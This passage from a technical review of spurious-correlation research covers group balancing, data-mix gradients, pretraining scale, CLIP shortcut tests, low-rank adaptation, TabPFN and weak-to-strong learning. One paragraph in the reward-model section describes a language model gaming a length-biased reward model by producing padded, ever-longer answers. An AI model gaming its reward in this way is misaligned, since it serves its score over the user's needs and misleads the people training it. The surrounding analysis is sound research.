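The clearest evidence comes from the digits, which Alloula and colleagues coloured red or green before training a small network to tell odd from even. In the network's features, red and green digits were about as far apart as random groups, while low digits (below 5) and high digits were about twice as far apart. Accuracy on low or high digits fell sharply as that group's share of the training data fell, but accuracy on red or green digits hardly changed when their share fell. The other explanations cannot account for this difference, since all these groups had the same size, class balance and initial accuracy.

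On the three real datasets, separation and sensitivity were significantly correlated. The correlation also held for two other measures of distance, for full fine-tuning and for training from scratch, where the slopes of the loss were about ten times as steep as with last-layer refitting. Separation stayed almost constant when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on different mixes. They suggest this is because frontal and lateral X-rays show the same disease in different ways, so any accurate network has to treat them differently.

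Each correlation is based on few data points, though. HAM10000 has five, one per attribute, and a correlation over five points must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. One of the five attributes, lesion location, also fits the correlation badly. Its two groups were about as close together as random groups, yet accuracy under full fine-tuning changed by 8.2 points with their share of the training data.

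Differences in class proportions could also explain part of the pattern. In MIMIC-CXR, 35 per cent of the portable-scanner images show fluid, compared with 11 per cent of the others. A last layer fitted only to portable-scanner images will therefore give probabilities of fluid that are too high for the other images, and its loss on them will rise even if the features work equally well on both groups. Across the dataset's 11 groupings, the correlation between the size of the loss slope after last-layer refitting and the difference in positive rates is about 0.8, based on the first version's tables. AUC, which does not depend on the overall level of the probabilities, changed by at most 0.003.

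Class proportions can't be the whole explanation, because full fine-tuning also raised AUC, by as much as 0.089 on CivilComments and 0.077 on HAM10000. Alloula and colleagues also find that separation is correlated with the AUC slopes. But class proportions could explain the results for last-layer refitting, the case that the theorem covers, more easily than the other results.

To test whether the correlation was causal, the researchers reduced the separation. While first training a network on MIMIC-CXR, they penalised the distance between the average features of frontal and lateral images within each class. Across five attributes with high separation, the mean distance fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and the average effect of a group's share on its accuracy fell from 1.0 point to zero. Overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4 to 73.7 per cent.

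That result supports the hypothesis, but the effect that disappeared was small. The network also lost almost six points of accuracy, so it may just have lost the features that made the shares matter. The theorem doesn't help to interpret the result either, because at distances of 0.995 and 0.87, 2ε is well above 1, the largest possible change in accuracy.

### Choosing what to balance

The hypothesis can be used to decide which attributes are worth balancing. Alloula and colleagues tried this with CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, two large networks each pretrained on over a million images. They passed MIMIC-CXR images through each network and measured how far apart the groups were. Groups defined by view or scanner type were furthest apart, followed by those defined by age, sex and ethnicity, so the hypothesis implied that the imaging attributes should be balanced first.

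They then trained a single layer on 16,000 images. Splitting the images evenly by view or scanner type, rather than taking them all from one group, raised the average accuracy of the two groups by more than two points with CheXagent and more than three with the other network. An even split by sex or race had little effect. Across all the attributes, the correlation between separation and sensitivity was between 0.60 and 0.95. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights inside CheXagent gave a similar result, with a gain of about three points for view and none for sex.

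An even split easily beats a training set with no lateral X-rays. A more typical choice is between 80/20 and 50/50, and the slopes don't show which is better. If each group's accuracy rose linearly with its share of the training data, and the slope were the same for both, one group would lose exactly what the other gained, and every split would give the same average. Since an even split raises the average, accuracy must rise steeply with a group's first examples and then level off. Alloula and colleagues don't offer a method for finding the best split, and they warn that a precise target such as 40/60 would probably be unreliable.

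### Whether equal shares are best

*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* studies which mix of the four groups is best, using the Gaussian model introduced earlier with m₁ = m₂ = 2. Three numbers describe any mix: the share of one class, and the fraction of bias-aligned examples in each of the two classes. The researchers tried 49 values of each number, which gives 117,649 mixes, and calculated the adjusted accuracy of the best linear classifier for each mix.

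Equal groups give an adjusted accuracy of 0.921. Nearly 12,000 mixes, a tenth of the total, exceed 0.918, which is 0.3 percentage points lower.

In this model, no mix of groups gives higher adjusted accuracy than a balanced one, because adjusted accuracy is accuracy on balanced data, and the best classifier for balanced data is by definition the one that balanced training data produce. Some unbalanced mixes do equally well. If both classes are the same size and the attribute is unrelated to the label, the best classifier ignores the attribute. For example, a set of cats and dogs in equal numbers, with 90 per cent of each photographed on grass and 10 per cent in snow, gives the same classifier as a set with four equal groups.

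This depends on the model having unlimited data. A real network that sees few animals in snow may learn poor features for them, which the calculation does not include.

To test the idea on real networks, the researchers built 343 training mixes for each of four datasets: new versions of Waterbirds and UrbanCars, and subsets of CelebA and CivilComments. Each of the three numbers took seven values from 0.125 to 0.875, so the test did not cover correlations as strong as the 95 per cent correlation in the original Waterbirds. On every dataset, many unequal mixes performed about as well as the balanced mix, or better.

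On the Waterbirds version, the balanced mix reached 95.3 per cent, while the best tenth of the mixes reached between 95.9 and 96.6. Picking the best of 343 single runs favours mixes that scored well by chance. When the researchers repeated the top mixes with three random seeds, the mixes' average scores ranged from 95.4 to 96.5 per cent. The lowest average is about the same as the balanced mix's score, so there is stronger evidence that many mixes match the balanced one than that some beat it.

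### Following the gradient

If many mixes are nearly optimal, the shortest way to one of them may not lead towards equal groups. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* finds a direction by differentiating adjusted accuracy A with respect to each of the three numbers. A change in the mix affects A only through the classifier, which has two free values in this model, the relative weight t on the nuisance feature and a constant b. For each number p that describes the mix,

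$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial p} = \frac{\partial A}{\partial t}\,\frac{\partial t}{\partial p} + \frac{\partial A}{\partial b}\,\frac{\partial b}{\partial p}$$

The equations that define the best classifier give the changes in t and b. The method takes a small step in the direction of steepest increase, recalculates the gradient for the new mix, and repeats.

Suppose only 10 per cent of the animals are cats, and 90 per cent of both cats and dogs are on grass. The model is then 73.8 per cent accurate on cats and 98.6 per cent accurate on dogs, and the two figures average 86.2 per cent. The table shows the direction of a step of length 1 under each of the two strategies, as the paper defines them.

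| Quantity | Step towards equal groups | Gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cats | +0.71 | +0.97 |
| Fraction of dogs in snow | +0.70 | −0.16 |
| Fraction of cats on grass | −0.01 | −0.16 |

About half of the step towards equal groups consists of adding dogs in snow. This does not reduce the shortage of cats, and it introduces a correlation by making snow more common among dogs than among cats. The gradient step consists almost entirely of adding cats, and a small gradient step raises adjusted accuracy 1.7 times as much as a small step towards equal groups.

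For real data, the method needs values for m₁ and m₂. The researchers train one network, measure its accuracy on the four groups, and solve for the values that would produce those accuracies. For three of the four datasets, the estimates of m₂ are exactly 8.0, 2.0 and 2.0, which may mean the solver stopped at a preset value. A variant that uses only the sign of each derivative gave the same results when the researchers changed the estimates by 10 per cent either way, but the estimates could be off by more than that.

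The researchers took ten steps along the gradient from each of the 343 mixes, and ten steps towards equal groups from the same starting points. The gradient's advantage over balancing was largest where one class made up nearly all the data, as the theory predicts. They acknowledge that the gradient is no better than balancing when the only problem is a spurious correlation that is equally strong in both classes.

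They then followed the two directions for longer, starting from three mixes on each dataset and adding data as they went. These were the worst-group accuracies after 15 steps, in per cent:

| Starting mix | Direction | Waterbirds version | UrbanCars version | CelebA subset | CivilComments subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gradient | 84.2 | 57.9 | 80.2 | 59.7 |
| 1 | Equal groups | 79.7 | 50.9 | 69.3 | 54.5 |
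| 2 | Gradient | 73.2 | 40.8 | 64.0 | 32.3 |
| 2 | Equal groups | 65.8 | 29.9 | 51.8 | 30.1 |
| 3 | Gradient | 90.5 | 49.3 | 76.9 | 61.6 |
| 3 | Equal groups | 88.4 | 45.9 | 75.5 | 51.4 |

The gradient did better in all 12 comparisons, by 6.5 points on average, even though it is designed to increase adjusted accuracy. But the researchers chose starting mixes for which the theory predicted a large advantage, so the average gain from arbitrary starting mixes would be smaller. With three runs per comparison, the difference in adjusted accuracy was significant at the 5 per cent level in 7 of the 12.

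They also compared the gradient with a version of Rolf and colleagues' scaling approach, which adds data to each group in turn and measures the effect. On the Waterbirds version, worst-group accuracy was 84.2 per cent with the gradient and 79.4 per cent with the scaling approach, which needed five training runs for each estimate of the direction.

The gradient can also set the target for resampling when no new data are available. The second starting mix for the Waterbirds version has 28 images in its smallest group and 6,404 in its largest. Oversampling to equal group sizes repeated each of the 28 images 229 times and gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6 per cent, about the same as without resampling. Resampling to the gradient's target repeated each one about 31 times and gave 54.1 per cent. Less repetition may explain much of that gain, since networks can overfit to a few repeated images.

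### Where the two accounts disagree

The two accounts give different reasons why adding data from a rare group can fail to help. For Alloula and colleagues, a group's share matters if the network represents the group differently. In the Gaussian model, the share matters if changing it alters the balance of the classes or the link between attribute and label.

The example of cats and dogs shows that separation alone does not make a group's share of the training data important. With m₂ = 2, animals of one kind on grass and in snow have a total variation distance of 0.84 in the model's features, so under the latent separation hypothesis the share of snow should matter a great deal. But if the classes are equal in size and snow is equally common in both, the best classifier is the same whether snow makes up none of the data or all of it. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees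 nothing about well-separated groups.

For a group's share of the training data to matter, the classifier must also need different evidence for different groups. This is never the case in the Gaussian model, because its core feature looks the same in every group. Fluid around the lungs, however, looks different from the front than from the side. The distance between features cannot distinguish the two cases, because it is large both for a background that the classifier can safely ignore and for a camera angle that changes how the disease looks.

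The experiments differ in a similar way. Alloula and colleagues changed how many examples came from each group but kept the rate of positive examples within each group fixed, while the gradient method can change the shares of all four combinations of label and attribute. Someone planning to collect data could therefore use separation to rule out attributes that hardly affect the features, and the gradient to correct unequal classes or a correlation between label and attribute. The two approaches lead to opposite recommendations for an attribute that is clearly visible in the features but unrelated to the label, so a few pilot runs with different shares would be a safer basis for the decision.

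## Does large-scale pretraining remove the problem?

Most of the image networks described so far started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining on far more data could reduce the harm from spurious correlations in two ways. A network that has seen many kinds of bird may extract the bird's features more cleanly, so the background would add less information about the label. Those features may also be easier to use from the first steps of fine-tuning, so the network would rely less on shortcuts.

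### Larger pretraining datasets

In 2023, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same vision transformer, ViT-B, from several sets of pretrained weights. ImageNet-1K is the usual version of ImageNet, and ImageNet-21K is a larger one with 21,841 classes. SWAG consists of public Instagram images labelled with their hashtags. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that an image and its caption get similar features. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent for ordinary fine-tuning (ERM), except in the column for retraining the last layer.

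| Pretraining data | Images | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, last layer retrained | NICO++ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | 49.4 | 81.2 | 33.3 | 40.4 |
| ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 69.9 | 88.9 | 50.0 | 47.5 |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 82.7 | 88.6 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 400 million | 26.5 | 77.4 | 33.3 | 42.2 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 45.2 | 78.4 | 30.0 | 49.2 |

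The first three rows are the best evidence that scale helps. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 33 points higher with SWAG pretraining than with ImageNet-1K. Retraining the last layer reduced that difference to 7 points, so the network had learned most of the features it needed even from the smallest pretraining set. Pretraining on the larger sets mainly made the network rely more on those features after ordinary fine-tuning.

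The gains were smaller on chest X-rays, which look very different from Instagram photographs. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet-1K lowered its worst-group accuracy on CheXpert from 59.2 to 45.3 per cent. Dataset size alone doesn't explain the results, because OpenAI's CLIP was pretrained on over 300 times as many images as the network in the first row and did much worse on Waterbirds after fine-tuning.

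### Image-text models without fine-tuning

CLIP can also classify images without further training. The user writes a short description of each class, and the model picks the description whose features are most similar to those of the image. The text features replace the last layer's weights, so a biased training set cannot influence them.

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that, on Waterbirds, OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3 per cent of waterbirds on water and 70.1 per cent of those on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1 per cent on land and 90.5 per cent on water. Worst-group accuracy was therefore far higher than after the fine-tuning in the table above, though the two tests may have used different versions of CLIP. The correlation in the Waterbirds training set cannot have caused the remaining 18-point gap between waterbirds on water and those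 on land.

Later work also finds that CLIP learns both stable features and shortcuts. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) reports that the model often uses the shortcuts. It correctly classified about 42 per cent of photographs of spiders on a beach when the alternative was a crab. *From What to How* (2025) compared several sizes of CLIP with linear classifiers on images that contain a known shortcut but not the object. CLIP mistook the shortcut for the object less often than the linear classifiers did, and larger versions did better, but ambiguous class names and writing in the image confused it more.

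The usual tests may overstate CLIP's robustness to spurious features. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out that these tests were typically designed around the mistakes of networks trained on ImageNet. They therefore built CounterAnimal, a dataset of natural photographs showing 45 kinds of animal, each in a common setting and a less common one. CLIP models with different architectures and pretraining data all did worse in the less common settings, while networks trained on ImageNet were little affected. Larger models and better pretraining data still helped.

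This result doesn't establish that CLIP relies on backgrounds more than other networks do. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) says that CounterAnimal's two sets were divided according to CLIP's own accuracy. If so, the benchmark favours ImageNet networks for the same reason that earlier benchmarks favoured CLIP.

Agarwal and colleagues also doubt that backgrounds explain the drop. They tested CLIP ViT-B/16, which misclassified 32.1 per cent of the easier set and 46.6 per cent of the harder one. To find the cause of each error, they hid regions of the image and measured which ones had supported the model's prediction. They attributed 6.2 per cent of the errors in the easier set and 7.3 per cent of those in the harder set to the background, so background errors account for only about a tenth of the difference between the sets. Confusion between similar animals, such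 as a jaguar and a cheetah, was much more common. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot fully explain the gaps.

The method may miss some of the background's influence, though. When two animals look alike, the animal gives little evidence for one label over the other, so a small contribution from the background can determine which label the model chooses. The heat map would still show that most of the support came from the animal, and the method would count the error as a confusion between species.

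A more direct test is to change the background and keep the object. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. It hardly changed for three classes and fell by more than 50 points for three others. Editing can damage the object, as it did in Alavi's experiments with generated edits, so the change of background may not account for the whole drop.

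### Models that answer questions about images

Newer image-text models answer questions in words and are not trained on one narrow task with a known shortcut. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts by starting from the mistakes of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrongly answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks. GPT-4o and then human reviewers narrowed these to 194 errors that a misleading feature seemed to explain. In one example, an umbrella suggests rain although the picture shows sunshine.

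The researchers then generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it for each question. They kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models was 30 percentage points less accurate with the feature present, a difference of only three images out of ten. If the feature had no effect and each model answered 70 per cent correctly, roughly 30 per cent of the questions would pass by chance. But 64 per cent passed, so many of the effects are probably real.

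The study tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and versions of Qwen and Llama. On the 124 original questions, accuracy ranged from 15.3 to 37.9 per cent, below the 40.7 per cent expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, it ranged from 64.0 to 85.5 per cent. GPT-4o scored low because the questions were selected from its own errors. The other models' scores show that they share many of those errors, but don't measure how often such errors occur in normal use. The results date from June 2025 and may not apply to later models.

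Asking the models to reason step by step helped little. A prompt that warned them about misleading features raised GPT-4o's score on the original questions from 16.1 to 41.9 per cent, Llama 3.2 11B's from 35.5 to 50.0 and Qwen2.5-VL 7B's from 37.9 to 51.6. Fine-tuning on the generated images had a larger effect, shown here on shortcuts the models had not seen in training.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, misleading questions | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, misleading questions | Qwen, ordinary questions |
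|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Misleading images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Misleading and ordinary images | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Yang, Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that models can learn to avoid shortcuts in general, and that they need shortcuts for some of their ordinary performance. A simpler explanation is that the models may have learned to reject the most obvious answer, which is always wrong in the misleading images. That habit would carry over to new shortcuts and would also lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions alone lowered accuracy by less than three points, so fine-tuning itself doesn't explain the drop.

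### Language models and reward models

Pretraining on more text has not reliably solved the problem for text classifiers. In 2023, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on CivilComments. BERT's worst-group accuracy was 65.6 per cent. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on much more text, reached 61.0 per cent, and GPT-2 reached 14.7. All of these models are small by current standards.

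In one comparison by Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, fine-tuned BERT had an average accuracy of 92.3 per cent on CivilComments but only 48.0 per cent on the worst group.

Reward models could have the same weakness. A reward model scores another language model's answers during that model's training, and it usually learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Suppose the better answer is longer in 70 per cent of pairs. Length is then a nuisance attribute, and the pairs in which the shorter answer is better are the bias-conflicting examples. A reward model with good average accuracy will give length some weight, especially where it cannot distinguish the answers by quality.

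The shift that follows is worse than a change in group proportions, because the language model is trained to raise its score and may produce longer and longer answers, including padded ones that never appeared in the original pairs. Balancing the pairs by length would remove the correlation in the training data, but it would not give the reward model examples of padding. Length is also difficult to remove because a longer answer is sometimes more complete and therefore better.

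### What adaptation can change

Adapting a pretrained model usually changes only part of it, and the part chosen limits what the adaptation can correct. Prompting changes no weights. A linear probe refits only the last layer, so it has the limits described earlier. A low-rank update adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix inside the network, so it can also change the features.

Training only a small part of a pretrained model can still introduce spurious correlations. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much better models do on images without the usual shortcuts than their ordinary accuracy would predict. CLIP lost much of its advantage on this measure after researchers fitted a linear probe to its fixed features with ImageNet data. The probe had learned ImageNet's correlations. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tests an extreme case with pairs of similar animals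 from CounterAnimal. Each animal appears against only one background in training, and the two backgrounds are swapped in testing.

The method of Gourabathina and colleagues, from February 2026, restricts the update further than a probe does. They train a network by ERM on 80 per cent of the training data and use the rest for adaptation. They weight the adaptation examples as in automatic feature reweighting (AFR), but without its correction for class sizes. The new step is to find the k directions along which the weighted features vary most. With V for those directions, h(x) for the features and A for a small matrix, the corrected scores are

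$$f(x) + A^\top V^\top h(x)$$

Training changes only A. The table gives worst-group accuracies, in per cent, when the researchers used no group labels.

| Dataset | Model | ERM | Rank-constrained update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 69.1 | 90.1 |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 57.6 | 82.8 |
| CheXpert | ResNet-50 | 41.7 | 75.3 |
| CivilComments | BERT | 63.2 | 71.6 |
| MultiNLI | BERT | 66.4 | 69.7 |
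| MIMIC-IV, intensive-care records | Small network | 72.1 | 78.2 |
| GRACE, heart patients | Small network | 93.3 | 94.2 |

The update beat ERM on all seven datasets, but the gains on MultiNLI and GRACE are close to the variation between runs. The comparison on CivilComments is also doubtful, because the two figures in the table may come from different versions of the dataset. ERM's average accuracy there was 85.4 per cent and the update's was 91.4 per cent, yet ERM reached 92.3 per cent in the paper's other comparison.

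The restriction itself seems to matter. An unrestricted update of the last layer reached 82.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 56.4 on CheXpert. If the background dominates the directions of highest variance, a correction along those directions can cancel its influence without disturbing the rest of the classifier. This would also fit the small gain on MultiNLI, where whitening the features did not help either. The researchers mostly tested the method on ordinary-sized networks, so the results provide little evidence about very large ones.

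### Adapting a model for tabular data

The tabular network TabPFN needs no training on a new table. It takes the labelled rows and the new row as input, compares the new row with each labelled row, and assigns the labelled rows weights that sum to 1. The probability of a label is the total weight on the rows that have it. In the simulation described earlier, when the new row came from a minority group, typically only 23 per cent of the weight went to labelled rows from that group.

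In October 2026, Kim and colleagues adapted version 3 of the model by training a network of 8,320 parameters, 0.016 per cent of the model, that changes these comparisons. They clustered the rows within each class and applied group DRO to the resulting groups. After adaptation, 56 per cent of the weight from minority rows went to their own group.

The choice of loss mattered much more than the choice of which parameters to update. Across five tabular benchmarks, fine-tuning the whole model with the ordinary loss gave an average worst-group accuracy of 48.0 per cent, within 0.1 points of the result without fine-tuning. With group DRO, updating the whole model gave 69.0 per cent and updating only the small network gave 72.6. Part of this gain probably comes from correcting class imbalance, because each group contains only one class. Four other tabular models also improved on these benchmarks,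 by 15 to 22 points.

The gain did not hold everywhere. On the task of predicting income from US census data, the results depended on the state.

| Training state | Test state | TabPFN-3, worst group | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Arizona | 59.9% | 70.4% |
| Michigan | Michigan | 63.5% | 71.9% |
| Massachusetts | Massachusetts | 77.0% | 70.9% |
| Arizona | Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% |
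| Michigan | Arizona | 59.1% | 68.8% |
| Massachusetts | Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% |

Both drops occurred with training data from Massachusetts, where the original model's worst group was already doing comparatively well. A second version of the method, which replaces group DRO with a different robust objective, also lowered accuracy in those two cases. A user without group labels could not see this directly.

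### Learning from a weaker model's labels

A strong pretrained model (the student) can sometimes learn a task from a weaker model's labels and outperform that weaker model (the teacher), which is called weak-to-strong generalisation. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied this when the data contain a small minority group. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority's share of the teacher's labelled data, $\eta_u$ its share of the data that the teacher labels for the student, and $\eta_t$ its share of the test data.

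They analyse a regression in which both models can represent the right answer and differ in how efficiently they learn it. In the simplest case, the student has unlimited data from the teacher and represents the groups in a completely different way. The errors are then proportional to

$$\text{teacher: } p + (\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2 D \qquad\qquad \text{student: } 1 + (\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2 D$$

Here D measures how far apart the groups lie in the teacher's features, and p, which is at least 2, measures how much the teacher mixes group information into its core features. The student cannot copy the teacher's separate mistakes on each group, so it learns their average over its own training data. That average is smallest when the group proportions in this data match those in the teacher's training data.

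With p = 2, D = 20 and a balanced test set, the teacher's error is 6.05 if the minority makes up 5 per cent of its data. The student's error is 1 if its data have the same mix and 5.05 if they are balanced, so balancing the student's data removes most of its gain over the teacher. If the minority makes up 40 per cent of the teacher's data and 10 per cent of the student's, the student's error is 2.8, which is higher than the teacher's 2.2.

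Experiments with five pretrained image networks (ResNet-18, CLIP ViT-B/32, ConvNeXt-L, DINOv2 and MAE) agreed with the main prediction. On Waterbirds and three similar datasets, the student's average advantage over a biased teacher shrank as the student's data became more balanced. When the teacher was trained on balanced data, making the student's data more balanced helped the student.

For mismatched data, Liu, Dong and Lei also propose retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about, using the generalised cross-entropy loss from Learning from Failure. That method used the loss to exaggerate a network's bias, but here it limits the influence of the teacher's wrong labels. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and data mix. The mean relative gain ranged from 4.3 per cent on a dataset of faces to 11.7 per cent on ImageNet-9. All three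 failures involved MAE with a biased teacher and balanced data for the student. They trained only the last layer and used only images in every experiment, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds when a language model learns from a weaker one.
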